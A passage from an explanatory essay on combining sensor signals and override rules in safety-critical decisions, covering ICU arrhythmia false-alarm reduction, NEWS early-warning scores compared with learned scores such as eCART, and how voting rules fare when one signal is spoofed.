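The mechanism that hands over control can also fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that voting and handover logic adds complexity and new kinds of failure, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

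### Limits that rarely apply

A learned model can make a limit irrelevant without breaking it. If one camera supplies three features to the model and each has a cap of 2, the camera can still add up to 6 to the total. Designers who want to limit the camera have to cap its combined contribution. Retraining can also undo a cap by lowering the action threshold, unless the designers keep the threshold constant.

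An override may also apply so rarely that the learned score determines almost every decision. A rule that always summons a doctor for a heart rate above 200 does little if most patients who deteriorate never reach 200. Designers can check for this by counting how often each limit changes a decision. *SafetyNet* reports why its fallback took over, and the main causes included paths that left the drivable surface or would have hit another road user.

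If the count is zero, the limit may be useless, or it may guard against a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Ordinary driving data can't show which. To find out, engineers have to cause the failure on purpose, as *Synergistic Simplex* did by hiding the obstacle, and see whether the car stops.

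## Bedside alarms: checking one waveform against another

Sensors in intensive care units fail so often that nobody has to induce failures to study them. Monitors sound an alarm when the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, appears to show a dangerous rhythm. Most patients also have a sensor that records their pulse. A monitor that checks the ECG against the pulse can silence many false alarms, but it may also silence real ones when the pulse looks normal.

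### Why movement fools the ECG but not the pulse

An ECG monitor measures differences of about a thousandth of a volt between electrodes on the skin. When a patient moves, the electrodes shift and add voltages of their own. Brushing teeth can produce a trace that looks like ventricular tachycardia (VT), a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers.

Unlike the ECG, the pulse sensors don't measure voltages on the skin, so a loose electrode doesn't affect them. One is a pressure sensor connected to a thin tube in an artery, which only some patients have. The other, a pulse oximeter, shines light through a fingertip and records how the absorption changes with each beat. In *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias*, Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues expect only large body movements to disturb the ECG and the pressure sensor together.

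*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) shows a false alarm for ventricular tachycardia (VT). Six of the patient's seven ECG leads, which are views of the heart from different combinations of electrodes, seemed to show VT. The seventh, which didn't use the right-arm electrode, showed a normal rhythm. The blood pressure and pulse oximeter signals also showed normal pulses at the normal rate. But the monitor reported 162 breaths a minute, because it measured breathing through the same electrodes as the ECG. Checking the ECG against the breathing signal would have seemed to confirm that something was wrong.

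### How many alarms are false

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 77 beds produced about 2.6 million alarms, including silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose ECG was very weak in most leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms they judged. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

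Alarm fatigue occurs when staff hear so many false or unimportant alarms that they stop responding to them properly. Drew and colleagues describe a death, reported in the press in 2010, in which a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

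Removing the false alarms would not solve the whole problem. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of the 168 real VT alarms were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein et al., 2022) reviewed 69 publications and found that most tried to remove false alarms, not real ones that require no action.

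### The 2008 blood-pressure check

In 2008, Aboukhalil and colleagues tested a check on 5,386 ECG alarms for life-threatening conditions from 447 patients, all of whom had a pressure line in an artery. Two reviewers judged each alarm independently, and a more experienced reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers found 42.7% of the alarms to be false.

When the ECG raises an alarm, the check works as follows:

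1. It takes 17 seconds of the pressure waveform, 13 from before the alarm and 4 from after. Even with this delay, the alarm sounds within the 10 seconds that the US standard allows.
2. It examines the shape, size and timing of each pulse. If too many look abnormal, it treats the pressure signal as unreliable and lets the alarm sound. It skips this step for a stopped or very slow heart, where missing pulses are what it is looking for.
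3. It compares the pulse with the alarm. If the ECG suggests that the heart has stopped (asystole), the check silences the alarm when no gap between pulses is longer than three seconds. It silences a VT alarm only if every pulse looks normal and even the shortest gap corresponds to fewer than 80 beats a minute.

The pressure reading is therefore a veto signal, but it can stop the alarm only if it is usable and contradicts the ECG. If the reading is too noisy to use, the ECG is a sole trigger again. Under a plain AND rule, a noisy pressure reading could block a real alarm.

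The researchers wrote the rule by hand but used about half the data to choose its 13 numerical settings. Among the settings that silenced the fewest real alarms, they chose those that silenced the most false ones. The table gives results for both halves. The last column is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Alarm | Number | False before the check | False alarms silenced | Real alarms silenced | False among alarms still sounding |
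|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 579 | 90.7% | 93.5% | 0% | 39% |
| Very slow heart | 717 | 29.3% | 81.0% | 0% | 7% |
| Very fast heart | 1,877 | 23.1% | 63.7% | 0% | 10% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 1,900 | 46.6% | 33.0% | 9.4% | 39% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 313 | 79.6% | 58.2% | 0% | 62% |

Overall, the check silenced 59.7% of the false alarms. Aboukhalil and colleagues report that the false-alarm rate fell from 42.7% to 17.2%, but 17.2% is the remaining false alarms as a share of all the original alarms, including those silenced. About 24% of the alarms that staff would still hear would be false.

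The zeros for asystole and ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, are based on few real cases. The half of the data not used for tuning contained only 19 real asystole alarms. A check that wrongly silenced one in ten real alarms would still have a 14% chance of silencing none of those 19.

### Why ventricular tachycardia is the hard case

The check silenced about 292 false VT alarms and 95 real ones, so about one in four of the VT alarms it silenced was real. It silenced a smaller share of the real VT alarms in the test half (4.0%) than in the half used for tuning (14.5%).

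In asystole the heart pumps no blood, so a normal pulse proves the alarm false. In VT the heart still beats and may pump enough blood to produce a normal-looking pulse, especially if the episode is short or not very fast. Five abnormal beats in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, and at 100 beats a minute they take only three seconds. Some fast beats also pump too little blood to register as a pulse. If only every second beat registers, a heart rate of 150 looks like a pulse of 75, which is slow enough for the check to silence a real alarm.

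Some false VT alarms are harder to contradict. *SL-S4Wave* (2026) shows one caused by atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that starts in the upper chambers. The electrical signal took an unusual path through the heart, which made the beats look like VT. When the heartbeat really is fast and the monitor is wrong only about where it starts, a fast pulse seems to confirm the false alarm.

A contradicting pressure reading occurred in 33.0% of false VT alarms and 9.4% of real ones, so its evidence score is ln(0.094 / 0.33) = −1.26. That is only moderate evidence against VT, and using it as a veto would treat it as conclusive. Aboukhalil and colleagues suggest using the check for every alarm except VT. On their data, this would silence no real alarms, and about 28% of the remaining alarms would be false.

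### The 2015 challenge

Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, organised a contest through PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings. Entrants could train their programs on 750 alarms, and the organisers tested them on another 500 that they kept hidden. The score was

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

where TP is the number of real alarms kept, TN false alarms silenced, FP false alarms kept and FN real alarms silenced. On the test set, keeping every alarm would score 31 and silencing every alarm would score 30.

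The formula multiplies missed real alarms by five, but only in the denominator. At a score of about 80, silencing one more real alarm lowers the score as much as keeping about four more false ones. By this standard, the 2008 check silenced too few false VT alarms, about three for each real one. In the test half alone, it silenced about eight for each real one, which would be enough.

*False alarm reduction in critical care*, by Clifford, reports that the winning program for real-time use scored 81.39, keeping 92% of real alarms and silencing 88% of false ones. In a separate event, programs could also use data from the 30 seconds after the alarm. The winner of that event scored 85.04, keeping 99% of real alarms and silencing 80% of false ones. However, staff can't always wait 30 seconds.

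The organisers also supplied a simple pulse check much like the 2008 one. It scored 45.07, keeping 86% of real alarms and silencing only 38% of false ones. The organisers had warned that it was particularly unsuitable for VT and ventricular fibrillation, which made up just over half the test alarms. Its low score does not show that hand-written rules are inferior to learned models, because *SigmaMedStat* (Ramachandran, 2026) classes the real-time winner as a rule-based system too, though one that analysed the shape of the heartbeats in more detail.

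Combining programs by an equal vote helped only when the organisers chose the programs carefully. The 13 entries that did best on the training data scored 84.26 together, better than any single entry, while a majority vote of all 38 scored 60.15. VT was again the hardest alarm, with a best score of 76.7 in the papers that followed the contest, compared with 97.4 for asystole.

### A network trained with simulated blood flow

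The most recent learned systems focus on ventricular tachycardia (VT). *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) uses 5,037 VT alarms from three US hospitals, of which about 71% were false. The paper trains a neural network on 80% of the alarms and tests it on about 10%. For each alarm, the network uses the preceding ten seconds of ECG (up to 12 leads), blood pressure and pulse oximeter signals.

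During training the network also has to reproduce the patient's blood-pressure waveform. It estimates six quantities, such as the heart rate and the stretchiness of the arteries, and a simple model of the circulation turns them into a simulated waveform. The main equation is

C × dP/dt = Q − P/R

where P is the pressure, Q the blood flowing out of the heart, R the resistance of the smaller vessels and C the stretchiness of the arteries. Pressure rises when blood enters the arteries faster than it drains away. An electrical artefact moves no blood, so a network that mistakes one for VT should make larger errors on the pressure task, and training should correct it.

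The finished system does not include the simulation. The network has learned from the pressure waveform, but the system has no rule for when that waveform may override the ECG.

| Version, tested on the same VT alarms | Score (average and spread over five runs) |
|---|---|
| Network without additions | 80.84 ± 2.88 |
| Trained on recordings with added noise and gaps | 81.71 ± 2.24 |
| The same, and reproducing the pulse waveforms without the simulation | 84.16 ± 0.68 |
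| The same, but using the simulation for blood pressure | 85.08 ± 1.65 |

The best version kept 95.8% of real alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it kept were real, so it silenced about 86% of the false ones. The test set contained only about 145 real alarms, of which this version missed about six. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the simulation. But the simulation adds only 0.9 points to the version that reproduces the waveforms without it, which is less than the variation between runs, so requiring the model to predict the pulse may matter more than the physics.

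*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) puts a fixed limit on a learned model, using the same collection of alarms. The system keeps an alarm, silences it or defers the decision. The user sets the largest acceptable share of real alarms among those silenced, and the system stays below it with 95% confidence. With a 5% limit, it silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of real ones. That works out to about 0.8% real alarms among those silenced, compared with 25% for the 2008 check on its own VT data. The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but several may come from one recording.

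### A noisy channel is worse than a missing one

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues also simulated a failed pulse sensor by removing its channel or replacing it with random noise, and measured how many points the network lost in a single run.

| Failed channel | Points lost when missing | Points lost when replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 1.33 | 4.98 |
| Pulse oximeter | 4.85 | 6.42 |

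The network receives a marker for each channel that is present. A missing channel has no marker, so the network can rely on the others. When noise replaces the signal, the marker remains, so the network treats the noise as a reading. Only 36% of recordings include blood pressure, so the loss in those recordings is probably much larger than the 4.98-point average.

Designers could add the quality test from the 2008 check so that the network treats a noisy channel as missing. If the test caught all the noise, the loss from a faulty pressure sensor would fall from 4.98 points to about 1.33. The test would not catch a forged pulse that looks clean.

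### Which results can be compared

The rise from 81.39 in 2015 to 85.08 in 2026 does not measure progress, because the tests were different.

| Test | Alarms scored | Kinds of alarm | Waveform available | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 check | 5,386 | Five | 13 seconds before, 4 after | 43% |
| 2015 challenge, real time | 500 | Five | Five minutes before | 69% |
| 2026 network | About 500 | VT only | 10 seconds before | 71% |

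Comparisons within one test are fairer. In 2015, the organisers scored the simple pulse check and the winning programs on the same hidden alarms, so the 36-point gap between them is informative. The versions of the 2026 network can also be compared with each other and with an earlier network that scored 80.08 on the same collection with the same ten-second window. Another network achieved a positive predictive value of 95% while keeping 94% of real alarms, but it used six minutes of data, including some from after the alarm. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues do not include the 2008 check in their comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much a learned model improves on it. Ramachandran's system uses only 498 of the 750 public recordings from 2015, and it misses 41% of real alarms.

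The patients also differ. About 87% of VT alarms were false in San Francisco, compared with 47% in the 2008 data. Drew and colleagues point out that patients with a pressure line are usually sedated, so they move less and produce fewer artefacts.

Better ECG analysis can also reduce false alarms without a second sensor. The nurse scientists in San Francisco could judge 94% of alarms from the seven ECG leads alone, and in 91% of false asystole alarms at least one lead showed a heartbeat. The hospital in the 2008 study had set its monitors to analyse a single lead, so the pressure check may have removed some false alarms that analysing the other leads could have prevented. *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* reports that a newer ECG program produced 66% fewer false alarms on the San Francisco recordings without missing more real events. That figure excludes 24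 patients whose monitor settings or heart conditions had caused 81% of the false alarms. Still, better ECG analysis can help patients without a pressure line, and only 28% of the San Francisco alarms came with a pressure waveform.

### What commercial monitors do

Some commercial monitors do check the ECG against the pulse. GE Healthcare's IntelliRate program combines the ECG with arterial pressure, pulse oximetry or both and, according to a company brochure, displays the heart rate from the source most likely to be accurate. Aboukhalil and colleagues cite an early test of GE's method on 151 alarms, in which the positive predictive value rose from 74% to 86% and the detection rate stayed at 94%. There were no separate results for VT.

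Mindray's *CrozFusion Clinical Information Leaflet* describes a more limited veto. The pulse can cancel a VT alarm only when the ECG is noisy. If the ECG is clear, the alarm sounds even when the pulse does not match, which would protect a patient whose heart beats 150 times a minute but produces only 75 pulses. Staff must switch the program off during cardiopulmonary resuscitation and when certain machines support the circulation, because the pulse may then come from the treatment rather than the heart. *Real-Time Fusion of ECG and SpO2 Signals to Reduce False Alarms*, by Su, Liu and colleagues at Mindray, reports silencing over 60% of false life-threatening alarms and no real ones, but these are the company's own results.

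*Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* (Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of alarm rules that require several sensors to agree, run on Philips monitors in a ten-bed heart-surgery unit. The alarm for ventricular tachycardia with falling blood pressure sounded once in 564 patient-days. It was correct, but one alarm is too few to judge the rule. The alarm for pressure on the heart from trapped fluid or air was correct only once in 24 times, because infusions and badly positioned sensors distorted one of the readings. The rules could not detect anything in patients who lacked a required sensor. The ordinary alarms stayed on throughout, so the rules increased the total number of alarms.

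The 2026 network has not had such a bedside trial, and its developers tested it only on stored recordings. It is fast enough for bedside use, since it needs at most four milliseconds to judge an alarm on a graphics processor. A bedside trial would need to measure whether staff had become more responsive, but Chromik and colleagues found no standard measure of alarm fatigue.

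## Hospital early-warning scores: one extreme reading or several mild ones

Outside intensive care, nurses usually measure patients' vital signs every few hours and use an early-warning score to decide who needs a doctor. The UK's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds points for mild abnormalities and has a separate rule for a single extreme reading. The Royal College of Physicians launched it in 2012 and updated it in 2017 as NEWS2. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) reports that English acute hospitals must use it for the adults they admit. Researchers have tested both the points and the extreme-reading rule on large sets of patient records and compared NEWS with learned scores on the same patients.

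### One patient through NEWS

In the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a reading in the normal range scores 0 for most vital signs, and readings further from normal score 1, 2 or 3. New confusion scores 3, and needing extra oxygen adds 2 points. The college's working group set the points by hand after analysing hospital data, reviewing existing scores and discussing them.

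Suppose a woman is in hospital with a chest infection, and nurses take these readings:

| Sign | 8 a.m. | Points | Noon | Points | 1 p.m. | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 | 108 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 | 104 | 1 | 116 | 2 |
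| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.2 | 1 | 38.6 | 1 | 38.8 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2** | | **6** | | **10** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) lists what staff must do at each total. At 8 a.m. a registered nurse assesses the patient, and staff repeat the observations within four to six hours. A total of 5 or more requires an urgent assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness, with observations at least every hour. Under the college's later *Additional guidance*, that assessment should happen within 60 minutes if a score of 5 or 6 is new for a patient. Because she has an infection, staff should also consider sepsis. At 1 p.m. her total is above 7, so a team with critical-care skills must assess her as an emergency and consider moving her to a higher-dependency or intensive care unit.

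A patient can reach a total of 12 without any reading extreme enough to score 3, by scoring 2 on each of five signs and 2 for supplemental oxygen. A rule that responded only to extreme readings would miss this patient.

Now suppose her breathing rate had been 26 at 8 a.m. and everything else had been normal. Her total would be 3, which is in the lowest band, but a single reading that scores 3 has its own rule. The nurse must tell the medical team, who review her and decide whether she needs more care, and staff must repeat the observations every hour. This rule is a hard override because it applies however low the total is. Staff can also override the score, because the college tells them to escalate care whenever a patient's condition worries them.

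Under the Royal College of Physicians (2012) version, a score of 3 on a single measurement led to the same urgent assessment as a total of 5. A single 3 can still lead to a doctor seeing the patient, but the college no longer treats the two as equal.

### What the single-reading rule adds

The college made that change after researchers had measured the rule's effects. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values* (2015), Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues calculated patients' risk of a serious outcome in the 24 hours after each set of observations. Compared with patients who had a total of 5, patients whose total of 3 came from one reading had about a quarter of the odds of a serious outcome, and patients whose total of 4 included a 3 had about half. Calling a doctor for any single reading that scored 3, as well as for totals of 5 or more, would have increased doctors' workload by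 40% and the number of serious outcomes detected by 3%, from 2.99 to 3.08 a day.

An extreme reading is weaker evidence of serious illness when the other signs are normal, because serious illness usually disturbs several signs at once. A fever, for example, normally comes with a faster pulse or faster breathing. A lone extreme reading may be a measuring error, or it may be normal for that patient, since some healthy people have low blood pressure. For the same reason, signal A's alarm in the earlier example was much weaker evidence when B and C raised no alarm.

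*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on 511 frail older patients, with a median age of 85, in three Belgian hospitals. The study compared NEWS with GEWS, a similar score that geriatricians designed for such patients. The events to predict were unexpected deaths, transfers to intensive care, moves to palliative care and urgent treatments. In the table, the detection rate is the share of observation sets that raised an alert, among those taken in the 12 hours before an event.

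| Rule | Alerts | Detection rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS total of 5 or more | 523 | 30.3% | 36.5% |
| The same, or any single 3 | 879 | 35.7% | 25.6% |
| GEWS total of 5 or more | 459 | 36.2% | 49.7% |
| The same, or any single 3 | 773 | 39.7% | 32.3% |

With the single-reading rule added, GEWS detected 0.102 more events and raised 1.463 more alerts a day on a 24-bed ward. That is about one extra event every ten days, with about 14 extra alerts for each, 13 of them false. For NEWS, the rule added 0.16 detected events and 1.66 alerts a day, or about 10 alerts per extra event. Several alerts can precede one event, so the rule may find fewer extra patients than the number of extra events counted here.

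Whether 14 alerts are too many depends on what each one requires. Baeyens and colleagues recommend calling the geriatrician when the GEWS total reaches 5, but immediately remeasuring all the vital signs after a lone 3. A lone 3 therefore has only an escalating role, and a false one takes a few minutes of a nurse's time instead of a doctor's visit.

GEWS also shows how much designers can improve a score without fitting a model. The geriatricians changed the cut-offs by consensus, so that a temperature of 38.5 scores 3 instead of 1, and they added points for pain and for the amount of oxygen. At an alert threshold of 5, GEWS raised fewer alerts than NEWS and detected more events. But 317 of the 348 events were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics or fluids. The other 31 were deaths and transfers to intensive or palliative care, and for these the two scores did not differ significantly in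 how well they ranked patients.

### The case for acting on one sign

At a federal hospital in North Chicago, any one of 14 warning signs is enough for staff to call the intensive care team, who arrive within ten minutes. Under the NEWS guidance for US veterans' hospitals, by contrast, a score of 3 on a single sign should not by itself lead to any intervention, or even to more frequent observations. Those hospitals call an emergency team when the NEWS total is 7 or more. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, examined 182 calls at the North Chicago hospital. Only 10 of the patients had a total of 7 or more, yet 122 moved to a higher level of care, including 58 who went to intensive care.

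The comparison favours the hospital's own system. It includes only patients for whom somebody had already called the team, so it can't show how many patients a points total would have found that the single signs missed. Gazmuri and colleagues also seem to have counted NEWS points only for the signs that prompted each call, which would leave out mild abnormalities in other signs. Nine of the 14 warning signs have no equivalent in NEWS, and those nine made up almost half of the signs that prompted calls. One of them, a general "condition of concern", was the second most common reason for a call. The study is therefore better evidence for including staff's worries than for ignoring points totals.

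Comparisons on the same vital signs mostly favour total scores, though sometimes only slightly. The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions in which NEWS predicted outcomes well, while 44 sets of single-reading criteria raised many alerts. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller difference among 1,586 emergency patients in Oslo. Some of the hospital's single-reading criteria, such as more than 40 breaths a minute, were much more extreme than the readings that score 3 on NEWS2, but those for low blood pressure and a fast pulse were almost the same. A NEWS2 total above 6 predicted death somewhat better, but the two methods predicted admission to intensive care and urgent treatment in the emergency department about equally well. Staff had already judged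 all these patients to be potentially critically ill, which makes it harder for any rule to separate them.

### A learned score on the maternity ward

eCART, short for electronic Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage, is a learned score. Its developers trained it on the records of general ward patients to predict who would soon die or need intensive care. Arnolds and colleagues applied it without retraining to 19,611 obstetric admissions and compared it with NEWS and three sets of maternity rules. The modified early obstetric warning system (MEOWS) uses the red and yellow rule described at the start. The maternal early warning trigger (MEWT) has the same structure with different thresholds. Under the maternal early warning criteria (MEWC), any abnormal reading is a sole trigger.

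The AUC in the table is the probability that a score rates an observation taken shortly before a patient deteriorated as higher risk than one that was not followed by deterioration.

| Score | AUC | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.86 | 0.006 or more | 41% | 3% |
| MEOWS | 0.74 | One red or two yellow | 61% | 13% |
| NEWS | 0.72 | 5 or more | 34% | About 3% |
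| MEWC | 0.71 | Any abnormal reading | 53% | 11% |
| MEWT | 0.65 | One severe or two milder | 31% | 2% |

The AUC understates how well the maternity rules perform. A yes-or-no rule has one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, and its AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of non-events that trigger no alarm. For MEOWS that is (61 + 87) / 2 = 74%, which matches the figure in the table. eCART gives a graded score, so it can also rank patients whom MEOWS puts in the same group.

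Comparing the rules at similar false-alarm rates is fairer. eCART detected 41% at a false-alarm rate of 3%, while MEWT detected 31% at 2%. eCART's lead is still useful, but much smaller than the gap between 0.86 and 0.65 suggests. Arnolds and colleagues also had to leave out parts of the maternity rules that were missing from the records, such as a nurse's unease or a persistent headache in a woman with pre-eclampsia.

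Only 43 women died or went to intensive care, so all these figures are less certain than one might expect from the number of admissions. Arnolds and colleagues also tested the scores on 88 new infections. Heart rate alone predicted these with an AUC of 0.79, higher than eCART's 0.77 or any other score's. Adding more signals can weaken a prediction if one of them already provides most of the information.

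### Three scores at seven hospitals

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of them, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. A newer version of eCART had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.829 for NEWS and 0.831 for NEWS2. The Epic Deterioration Index, a learned score from the medical-records company Epic, was lower than both NEWS scores at 0.808.

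To compare alerts fairly, Edelson and colleagues chose thresholds for the other scores that matched the detection rate of a NEWS total of 5, or the false-alarm rate of a total of 7. They used only the totals, so the comparison did not include the single-reading rule.

| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations with an earlier alert | Positive predictive value of one observation | Median warning |
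|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 17.3% | 22 hours |
| NEWS, 5 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 9.5% | 31 hours |
| Epic, 41 | 121,471 | 13,685 | 6.3% | 31 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Epic, 54 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 14.5% | 1 hour |

At the lower threshold, eCART missed 66 deteriorations that NEWS detected, but it raised alerts in 41,540 fewer stays, or more than 600 fewer for each extra miss. Few hospitals would reject that tradeoff, especially where alarm fatigue is already a problem, although the median warning would also be nine hours shorter.

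At both thresholds, Epic's index had a lower positive predictive value than NEWS and detected fewer deteriorations. A hospital that replaced NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper, with Epic's index because it was learned from data could have ended up with more false alarms. The Rothman Index, also a learned score, had about the same AUC as NEWS. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared two general early-warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index, but had not reviewed Epic's, the most widely available of the three.

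The research team had a conflict of interest, because it included developers of eCART and had ties to AgileMD, which sells it. But NEWS and Epic's index also differed, and the team had no obvious reason to favour NEWS.

### More information or better weights?

eCART's lead does not show that learned weights beat hand-set ones on the same evidence, because eCART has more evidence. The version in the obstetric study also used laboratory results, age and earlier stays in intensive care. The version at Yale has 97 inputs, according to Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. They include blood tests, age, body mass index, the time of day and recent trends in the vital signs.

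Some of those inputs are valuable by themselves. In the obstetric study, creatinine alone, a blood test of kidney function, had an AUC of 0.70, almost as high as that of the full NEWS score. Designers could add points for abnormal creatinine to a hand-set score and perhaps close part of the gap without learning any weights.

But eCART also uses more information about the signs that NEWS already includes. Its four most important inputs are the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours, the concentration of oxygen the patient receives, the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours, and the heart rate. NEWS uses only the latest breathing rate and blood pressure, and records only whether the patient receives extra oxygen. If a patient's blood pressure falls sharply overnight and recovers by morning, the morning NEWS score includes no points for the drop.

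Accuracy also depends on the choice of model. Churpek and colleagues tested the newer eCART on about 1.8 million admissions to 21 hospitals, where its AUC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. An earlier eCART, which used logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.775 overall but did worse than NEWS in one of the three health systems (0.754 against 0.808). At similar detection rates of about 50%, the newer eCART had a positive predictive value of 9.0%, compared with 5.4% for NEWS.

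The exact points given to each vital sign may matter less than the choice of inputs or model. *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning* (2015) found that a version of NEWS that scores each sign as simply normal or abnormal performed better than every other score tested except NEWS itself. This fits the older finding that equal weights often do nearly as well as fitted ones. The simpler version could still add a lot of work for staff.

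To separate the effects, researchers would have to fit a model to exactly the readings NEWS uses, then test the model and NEWS on new patients. Neither Edelson and colleagues nor Churpek and colleagues report such a test. *MultiCardioNet* summarises a review of six studies, which found that statistical models needed 4.9 alerts for each true case and points scores needed 7.1. If those models also had extra inputs, the review's figures don't separate the effects either.

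### Do better scores improve outcomes?

An accurate alert helps a patient only if someone gives an effective treatment in time. According to Gazmuri and colleagues, a 2021 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that early-warning scores and rapid-response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned admissions to intensive care.

The evidence had changed little five years later. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. One meta-analysis found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced scores, but most of its studies were not randomised. Randomised trials showed no clear fall in unplanned intensive care admissions, no consistent fall in cardiac arrests, and little or no effect on length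 of hospital stay.

Most of the tools in those reviews were simple scores based on vital signs. Edelson and colleagues cite more encouraging results for learned systems. Studies at several hospitals found lower mortality among high-risk patients after an earlier version of eCART was introduced, and also after Kaiser Permanente, a US health-care group, introduced a learned system. With eCART, staff also moved patients to intensive care earlier and measured vital signs more often, which could plausibly have saved lives. But these studies report associations, so other changes in care may explain some of the improvement.

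There is similar evidence for maternity rules. Arnolds and colleagues cite a study in which serious complications became less common after hospitals introduced MEWT together with set treatment pathways. Because the two were introduced together, we can't tell how much the alarm contributed and how much the treatment did. A hospital that replaced MEWT with eCART and dropped the pathways might give worse care even if its predictions improved.

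The time staff have to respond may matter as much as a score's accuracy. Edelson and colleagues note earlier evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of showing signs of deterioration. At the higher threshold, Epic's index gave a median warning of one hour.

Successful treatment can also make a good score look inaccurate. If an alert brings a doctor who treats the patient before she needs intensive care, researchers working from the records will count the alert as false. At four of the seven Yale hospitals, response nurses were receiving alerts on their phones during the study. A randomised trial could assign some hospitals to NEWS and others to a learned score, with the same response teams in both groups. This would avoid the problem because researchers would compare deaths and complications instead of correct predictions.

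## What happens when a signal is spoofed

Hospitals can estimate how often their sensors fail by accident, but a spoofer chooses which signal is wrong, when, and in which direction. The spoofer may want to cause a false action, such as making a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, or to prevent a correct one, such as by hiding a real obstacle. Rules that make one of these attacks harder tend to make the other easier.

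### Forcing one signal on or off

Suppose an attacker controls one signal in the A, B and C example and can make it fire every time or never. The other two signals work as before.

| Rule | False alarms, no attack | A forced on | B forced on | Detection, no attack | A forced off | B forced off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 4.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 96% | 92% |
| A alone, or B and C together | 0.14% | 100% | 2.1% | 85.6% | 64% | 60% |
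| Any two | 0.044% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 83.2% | 64% | 48% |
| All three | 0.00004% | 0.04% | 0.002% | 38.4% | 0% | 0% |

Under the rule "A alone, or B and C together", an attacker who forces B on makes the system act whenever A or C fires. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 = 2.1%. If the attacker forces B off, only A can trigger the action, so the detection rate falls to A's 60%.

An attacker who controls a sole trigger can cause the action at will, but controlling a corroborating signal gives much less power to do so. Forcing B on raises false alarms from about 1,400 to about 21,000 per million cases. That is a serious nuisance, but an attacker who wants a false action at a particular moment will get it only about once in 48 tries.

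The pattern reverses when a signal is suppressed. With B silenced, "any one" still detects 92% of events, because A and C can each trigger the action alone. "Any two" detects only 48%. Under "all three", silencing any one signal stops the system from ever acting.

The cap on A described earlier turns the second rule in the table into the third. It limits the harm an attacker can do by forcing A on, but increases the harm from silencing B, which lowers detection to 48% with the cap and 60% without it.

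The signals also need different kinds of protection. Under "any two", forcing A on creates more false alarms than forcing B on, because either of the looser signals can then complete the pair. Silencing B does more damage than silencing A, because B detects more events. Designers with a limited security budget might therefore protect A mainly from being forced on, and B and C mainly from being silenced.

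### A pulse check under attack

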